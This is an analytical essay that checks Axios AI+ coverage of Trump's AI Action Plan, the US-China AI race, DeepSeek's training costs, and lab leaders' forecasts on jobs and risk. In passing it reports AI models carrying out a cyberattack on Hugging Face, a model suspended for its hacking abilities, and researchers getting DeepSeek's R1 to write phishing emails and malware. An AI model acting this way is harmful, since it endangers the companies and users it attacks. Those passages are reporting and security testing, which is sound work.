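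The preview's main omission was the plan's treatment of state AI rules. On this point, AI+ told readers only that the plan would promote "reducing regulatory burdens". The plan recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funds, and give less where those rules might make the funding less effective. Earlier that month, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's tax bill, so the administration was now trying to use federal funding to discourage state rules that Congress had refused to ban.

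Axios's website was not much clearer the next day. *Trump's AI Action Plan gives AI industry lots to smile about* (2025) listed federal preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state ones, among the issues the plan did not directly address. That is literally true, but the article did not mention the threat to funding. Trump returned to the subject in December 2025 with an order called *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

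### Did the plan ignore safety?

The same Axios article described most of the plan as a green light for industry, focused on innovation "rather than addressing concerns such as model safety". The article also listed environmental risks, job losses and the concentration of wealth as concerns.

This is too sweeping on model safety. Of the 30 sections in the plan's table of contents, six concern the testing, understanding or security of AI systems, or the dangers of their misuse. One is about interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. According to the Wikipedia article *AI Action Plan*, it calls for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to run a research program on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. Another calls for NIST and CAISI to publish guidelines for evaluating AI systems. Others cover biosecurity and national security risks in frontier models.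 LawAI welcomed the passages on interpretability and evaluation.

Still, research and guidelines do not oblige a developer to do anything. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven key features of Trump's AI plan* likened the proposed system of evaluations to "FDA approvals". The comparison is misleading, because a company cannot sell a new drug without approval, while a developer could release a model that had done badly in these tests. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, gave FedScoop a more balanced view, praising the work on evaluation but saying the plan "whiffs" by leaving out measures to ensure that companies develop AI responsibly. Axios was right about the plan's main emphasis, but its account would have been easier to defend if it had said that the plan put no safety duties on developers.

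Some of Axios's other complaints hold up better than others. The White House plan has a section on workers, which proposes retraining and a research hub on AI's effects on jobs, although the White House promises in the introduction that AI will complement Americans' work rather than replace it. Axios had a stronger case on the environment, because the White House rejects "radical climate dogma" in the same introduction.

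The article's most original point was that a plan to free the industry also contained "a time bomb" for it: the requirement that AI models bought by the government be ideologically neutral. Somebody has to decide what counts as neutral, and the order itself treats diversity programs as an example of dogma. In November 2024, AI+ had predicted that Republicans' hostility to limits on speech would discourage federal rules for AI, but eight months later that hostility helped produce the neutrality requirement.

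### The race with China

Axios AI+ correctly predicted that rivalry with China would dominate the policy debate, and the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 strengthened the argument. But after Trump declared at the plan's launch that America would win the AI race, the newsletter published an essay on 28 July that called the race "more a convenient fiction" than a conflict whose outcome matters.

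The essay's best argument was that nobody had defined what winning the AI race would mean. The builders of the atomic bomb and the Moon rocket knew their goal, whereas AI companies do not agree on what "smart" means or on which of two models is smarter. AI+ also pointed out that much of the pressure to beat China came from the industry itself, which had direct access to the White House through Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks. It also argued that any lead would mean little, because new methods spread quickly between companies.

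The administration had named a prize, though a vague one. The plan's introduction says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. The essay answered part of this by claiming that differences in language and culture meant America and its allies would never simply switch to Chinese suppliers. That argument leaves out the rest of the world and overlooks open models, which a business can download and adapt without making China its main supplier. The plan raised this concern, saying that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research. The essay said almost nothing about military uses of AI, where even a short lead might matter.

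The race with China has continued to shape policy. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring data center operators in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, to get a US license before supplying advanced chips to customers there, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). The rule is meant to keep China from using American chips in other countries' data centers.

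### Deregulation in late 2026

Two years on, the Trump administration looks less permissive than the "anything-goes household" described in November 2024. It has introduced voluntary reviews and, the Congressional Research Service reported, required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities.

The industry's position has changed even more. In January 2025, AI+ wrote that most Silicon Valley leaders "won't shed tears" over the end of Biden's rules. In July 2026, OpenAI models carried out a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. By September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk were all asking for more government oversight, Boak (2026) reported in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*. Trump refused, posting that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

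Two weeks later Trump signed an accord with the heads of the leading AI companies, who agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board committees to review the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", was voluntary but left open the possibility of turning its steps into law.

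On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal...* (2026). The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump did not say at the launch what powers it would have, so its creation is weak evidence of a turn toward regulation.

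His remarks in November were mixed. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS, so long as they did not leave the US far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). On 19 November, he told leaders at an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Business Standard reported. The two statements are compatible, since a president can accept guardrails that companies adopt voluntarily and still reject binding ones, which is roughly what Trump had been doing since June. The forecast of deregulation has therefore held up fairly well for the rules on AI developers, apart from the action against Anthropic. The forecast that talk of safety would fade was right for about a year and a half.

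## What AI companies claimed: DeepSeek and interviews with lab leaders

Anyone could compare AI+'s policy forecasts with the orders Trump later signed. But AI companies kept most of the evidence about their own costs, products and prospects private, so AI+ needed another way to test their claims.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

On 17 January 2025, ten days before DeepSeek caused Nvidia's shares to fall sharply, Axios AI+ led with the news that Chinese companies were building strong models with far less money, chips and power than their US rivals. Its main example was DeepSeek's V3, released in late December, which did about as well on benchmarks as OpenAI's 4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek said V3 had cost roughly $5.6 million to train. The company had used Nvidia's H800, a weaker version of a chip that the US barred from export to China in 2022. The US banned exports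 of the H800 too in 2023.

AI+ covered this story early and attributed the figure properly. But it put the figure next to the hundreds of millions of dollars that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reportedly spent to build and train their models, and the two sums don't cover the same costs.

DeepSeek explained its figure in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It multiplied 2.788 million hours of H800 chip use by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. Nearly all of those hours went on pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Teaching it to handle longer documents took 119,000 hours, and the final tuning took 5,000. DeepSeek said in the introduction that the total excluded earlier research and trial experiments.

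The $5.6 million is therefore an estimate of what one successful training run would cost a customer who rented the chips. It does not include buying the chips or paying researchers. The table of costs also does not list the cost of making the R1 model from which DeepSeek transferred reasoning ability to V3 during the final tuning.

The number of chip hours is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas for training costs to V3's size and data and arrived at about 2.5 million hours, close to DeepSeek's count. This estimate supports the company's arithmetic but doesn't cover the research the company left out.

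A fairer comparison than AI+'s is with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which performed about as well as V3 or worse. Training it took 30.84 million GPU hours on better chips, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is about eleven times as many hours as V3 took, so DeepSeek's advantage was still very large. Part of it came from V3's design, which uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights for each fragment of text.

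AI+ also wrote that US export controls had accelerated China's progress in building AI efficiently. It quoted DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said that money had "never been the problem" and that the problem was the bans on chips. His remark fits the idea that scarcity forced DeepSeek to economize, but it also suggests that the controls were hurting the company. Since US rules allowed sales of the H800 to China until 2023, V3 is weak evidence about whether the later, stricter controls worked.

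### The market scare

By 28 January DeepSeek had alarmed investors. Axios AI+ wrote that the scare had first undermined the industry's "religion of scale", the belief that AI will keep improving as long as companies add chips, money, power and data. It quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had written that AI gets "predictably better with scale". But the newsletter argued that gains from scaling had become harder to achieve over the past year, and that some of the biggest advances had come from building models differently. OpenAI's o1, for instance, improved on earlier models by using extra time and computing power while working out an answer.

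The o1 example shows that models can improve without getting bigger, but it is poor support for AI+'s suggestion that the industry might need less hardware, because a model that computes for longer before each answer needs more chips to serve the same number of users.

The second item reported that Nvidia had lost $600 billion of market value in a day while Apple gained more than $100 billion. AI+ concluded that what hurts companies selling AI is likely to help the many more companies buying it. This was a sensible reading of the two share prices, and useful to readers who had heard only about a crash. But one day's share prices reflect only what investors expect, and these investors had known about R1 for just a week.

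AI+ drew a useful distinction between DeepSeek's app, which sent users' questions to servers in China, and its open model, which a company could download and run on its own machines. Levi Gundert of the security firm Recorded Future explained the second option. Itamar Golan of Prompt Security warned that people tell AI "about everything", all of which the app's owner would receive. Both men worked for companies that sell protection against such risks, but the facts about the servers came from DeepSeek's own privacy policy. AI+ also reported that anyone could inspect R1's weights. This is true, but it offers limited reassurance because nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading billions of numbers.

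### A day with three chatbots

AI+ ran its own test later that week. In the issue of 31 January, Axios put identical questions to the DeepSeek app, to DeepSeek's model as hosted by the US company Perplexity, and to ChatGPT. It reported three of them:

- Asked what happened in China on 4 June 1989, the DeepSeek app declined to answer. The other two described the killing of protesters in and around Tiananmen Square.
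- Asked for dinners to suit a family with clashing diets, all three gave useful suggestions. The writer liked Perplexity's best.
- Asked to design a city for the year 2100, all three produced something clever. The two versions of DeepSeek both called their city EcoNova.

AI+ concluded that DeepSeek was generally on par with ChatGPT for the average user, and that Americans who wanted to try it had better options than the app.

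Including two versions of DeepSeek was the best part of the design. The app refused the Tiananmen question, but Perplexity's US-hosted version answered it, so the refusal probably came from how DeepSeek ran the app rather than from the model itself. The comparison isn't conclusive, because it rests on one question and Perplexity may have added its own instructions or search results.

The claim of equal quality had much less evidence behind it. AI+ told readers it had not tried coding or mathematics, the fields where DeepSeek claimed its most impressive results. Asking for dinner ideas would not have separated the best models of January 2025 from weaker ones. DeepSeek had suggested the city question itself when the writer asked for a prompt that would show off its abilities. Chatbots vary their answers, so a single try at each question gives only a rough impression. A day's trial can tell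 readers what a product is like to use and catch an obvious refusal, but it could not confirm AI+'s statement three days earlier that R1 performed comparably to o1.

The issue's second item had stronger evidence because specialists had looked for particular faults. Within minutes of starting its search, the security company Wiz had found an exposed DeepSeek database with more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats. DeepSeek secured the database before Wiz published its findings. Palo Alto Networks got R1 to write phishing emails and malware, and Enkrypt AI found that R1 was four times as likely as o1 to produce malware and other insecure code. AI+ added that US models could be tricked too, though researchers were finding that harder to do.

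### Did size matter after all?

In January 2025, Axios AI+ wrote that buyers of Nvidia's chips "may not need as crazy much as everyone assumed", though it did not say how much everyone had assumed. Demand clearly rose afterwards. On 22 July 2025, six months after the DeepSeek scare, AI+ reported that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI that year. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia's revenue reached $115.8 billion, up 103 percent from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Data centers supplied about 93 percent of that revenue.

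The technical half of the argument has held up much better. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's record on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms. SB 1047 and SB 53 used the same threshold. A reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic's strongest models had probably used more than 10^26 operations.

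Kaplan's other figures bear on what AI+ wrote about o1. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's index of abilities rose from 130 to 133 to 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 against o3's 149. The gains came from later training, as AI+ had suggested in writing about models that were built differently. These figures also come from a company, and the test settings varied between models. Kaplan was also using them to argue against an OpenAI proposal to use pretraining loss as the basis for limits on AI development.

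AI+ wrongly assumed that better methods would mean less spending. A company that can train a good model cheaply may use the savings to train more models or serve more customers. Reasoning models also need extra computing power for each answer.

### Forecasts from Davos and elsewhere

AI+ also got claims directly from executives, often at events. In Davos in January 2024, Fried interviewed Altman on a stage that Axios had set up for the week of the World Economic Forum. Axios AI+ led that day's issue with his statement that OpenAI's next big model "will be able to do a lot, lot more" than existing ones. Nobody could check this claim, because he named no task. Altman was more specific about a drawback of the technology. In the same interview, he said future products would have to allow "quite a lot of individual customization", which Axios' *Altman says ChatGPT will have to evolve in "uncomfortable"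 ways* (2024) also reported. He expected that customization to make people uneasy. He was partly admitting a problem, but he was also assuming that the products would be powerful enough to cause it.

By 17 October 2024, Axios AI+ had grown suspicious of AI manifestos. Its lead story, "The AI manifesto is having a moment", discussed essays by Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the investor Marc Andreessen. AI+ suggested that industry leaders were writing manifestos either because they saw breakthroughs coming in their labs or because they knew that the industry had been slow to deliver and the public needed persuading. It leaned toward the second explanation, arguing that industries don't need manifestos when people already want their products, and gave the iPhone as an example of a product that never had one.

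This warning about motives was fair, but it was a weak test of whether the claims were true, since companies also advertise popular products and a self-serving essay can be correct. Amodei had written that "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer, and AI+ quoted this without asking anyone outside the industry how likely it was. For the other side, it quoted Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, without mentioning that Nvidia sold AI chips. Huang said AI was already changing work in biology, climate research and engineering.

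In Davos a year after the Altman interview, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, told Fried that 2025 would be the year ChatGPT started "doing things in the real world for you". He expected AI agents to fill out forms and make restaurant reservations, probably within the year. Axios AI+ published his prediction on 22 January, and the next day OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could do both tasks.

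Weil's forecast was safe for someone in his job, since he was in effect previewing a product. The report on Operator in the issue of 24 January was much more critical than the interview. Axios AI+ pointed out that every demonstration showed a task people could already do easily without an agent. Users would have to supervise Operator and enter passwords, which used up most of the time it saved, and only US subscribers paying $200 a month could use it. The issue also recalled Google Duplex, a 2018 tool for booking restaurants by phone that Google dropped in 2022. These details helped readers judge Weil's prediction, but the issue did not mention him.

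Fried pressed him less on jobs. When she asked about workers' anxiety, he encouraged people to experiment with AI tools so they would understand the effects and could "participate in the change". That is good advice for an individual, and it also helps OpenAI's sales, but it leaves open whether workers will keep their jobs.

AI+ was more careful in July 2025, when Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. It explained that the organizers had certified Google's result, while OpenAI had not entered and had released its result itself. It also reported that neither company would release its model to the public for some time. In the same issue's lead, AI+ told the industry it was time to "put up or shut up" and complained that AI's promised benefits were still largely hypothetical. Solving five of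 six Olympiad problems was not one of those benefits, but it was a sign of progress that AI+ could have weighed in the lead.

### Amodei's forecast on jobs

The most widely repeated claim by a lab leader came from *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen's column on Axios's website, rather than from an AI+ interview. In May 2025, Amodei told them that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years.

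The column did little to test this. Its opposing view came from Altman, who also runs an AI company, and it quoted no economist. It listed layoffs at Microsoft, Walmart and CrowdStrike as signs that companies were pulling back, but quoted only CrowdStrike as giving AI as a reason. The column noted the irony that Amodei had spent that day on stage promoting products that could replace workers. It also disclosed that Axios managers had to explain why AI could not do a job before hiring for it.

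Amodei raised the charge of hype himself, saying that critics who say "You're just hyping it up" should ask themselves, "Well, what if they're right?" That possibility is a reason to prepare for a risk, but it doesn't make the forecast more likely to be true. His proposal for a "token tax" was a better answer. Under it, perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models would go to the government for redistribution. He pointed out that this was against his economic interest, which would be true if Congress passed the tax, but proposing it costs a company nothing.

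AI+ responded within days, arguing in its lead story on 30 May, "AI job cuts jump the gun", that companies were cutting staff before AI could do the work. Axios cited economists who recalled similar alarms about the personal computer and the internet, and critics who said that leaders like Amodei exaggerate AI's impact to justify raising enormous sums. The payments company Klarna, which had set out to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig", was hiring support workers again because customers wanted to be able to talk to a person.

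According to AI+, IBM had said in 2023 that AI could "soon" take over some 8,000 of its jobs, but by 2025 the company had replaced only a couple of hundred human resources workers and was hiring more programmers and salespeople. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, had given a longer timetable than "soon". He could "easily see" AI and automation replacing 30 percent of about 26,000 back-office roles over five years, according to Ford (2023), in *IBM's CEO expects A.I. to be so good at back office work*. That is 7,800 jobs by 2028, so in May 2025 IBM was well behind the pace, but the forecast still had three years to run.

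Krishna became the most prominent executive to disagree with Amodei in Axios. That summer he told Axios that dire warnings about jobs came from a "reality distortion field" among industry leaders. Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy* (2025) reported that in October he said he was confident AI would have a net positive effect on jobs at IBM. *IBM's CEO admits Gen Z's hiring nightmare is real* (Fore, 2025) reported that he began laying off thousands of people days after promising to hire more graduates. The layoffs don't prove him wrong about AI, since companies cut staff for many reasons. But IBM sells AI to other businesses, so Krishna had as strong an incentive to sound reassuring as Amodei did to sound dramatic.

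Amodei's company has since produced some of the best evidence against a sudden collapse in jobs. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market so far (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*, Fortune). Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, and it had not risen faster among people whose work involves many tasks that Claude can automate than among other workers. McCrory did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within another year.

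He did find that hiring of young people had softened in the occupations most exposed to AI. This matters for Amodei's forecast, which was mainly about entry-level work. US statistics sort unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who never gets a first one is not counted as an unemployed lawyer or programmer. In its May issue, AI+ had cited an Oxford Economics study that put unemployment at close to 6 percent among graduates aged 22 to 27, against just above 4 percent for the whole workforce. AI+ called the gap an early warning sign of AI's toll, although its figures could not separate the effect of AI from other reasons for employers to hire fewer beginners.

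The doubts that AI+ published have so far held up better than Amodei's numbers, but his forecast runs until May 2030. He has also changed his emphasis more than once. In May 2026 he said that automating most of a job could make people far more productive at the rest. A month later he warned that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

### A 25 percent chance of what?

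VandeHei interviewed Amodei again on 17 September 2025, on stage at the AI+ Summit in Washington. Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025) reported that Amodei stood by his concern about jobs but said "you can't be sure" of the outcome when things are moving so fast. He also attacked the Trump administration for letting American companies sell chips to China, calling the decision potentially disastrous for national security, according to the afternoon newsletter Axios PM (2025). Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so he also had a commercial interest in the issue.

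VandeHei then asked for his "p(doom)", industry slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster. Amodei said he hated the term, but gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) put the 25 percent figure in its headline and defined p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interpreted his answer as covering a wider range of disasters, including severe misuse and threats to systems societies depend on. It also reported that he gave a 75 percent chance that things go "really, really well".

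Those two numbers add up to 100, which leaves no room for a mixed outcome. Amodei was describing a mood more than a calculation, and an interviewer could have asked what he counted as "badly" and how he had arrived at a quarter. The figure was still circulating a year later, when Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed it alongside Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction, although the two men had answered different questions. By then Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a value of up to $2 trillion, and some critics dismissed a new warning from one of its employees as "fear marketing".
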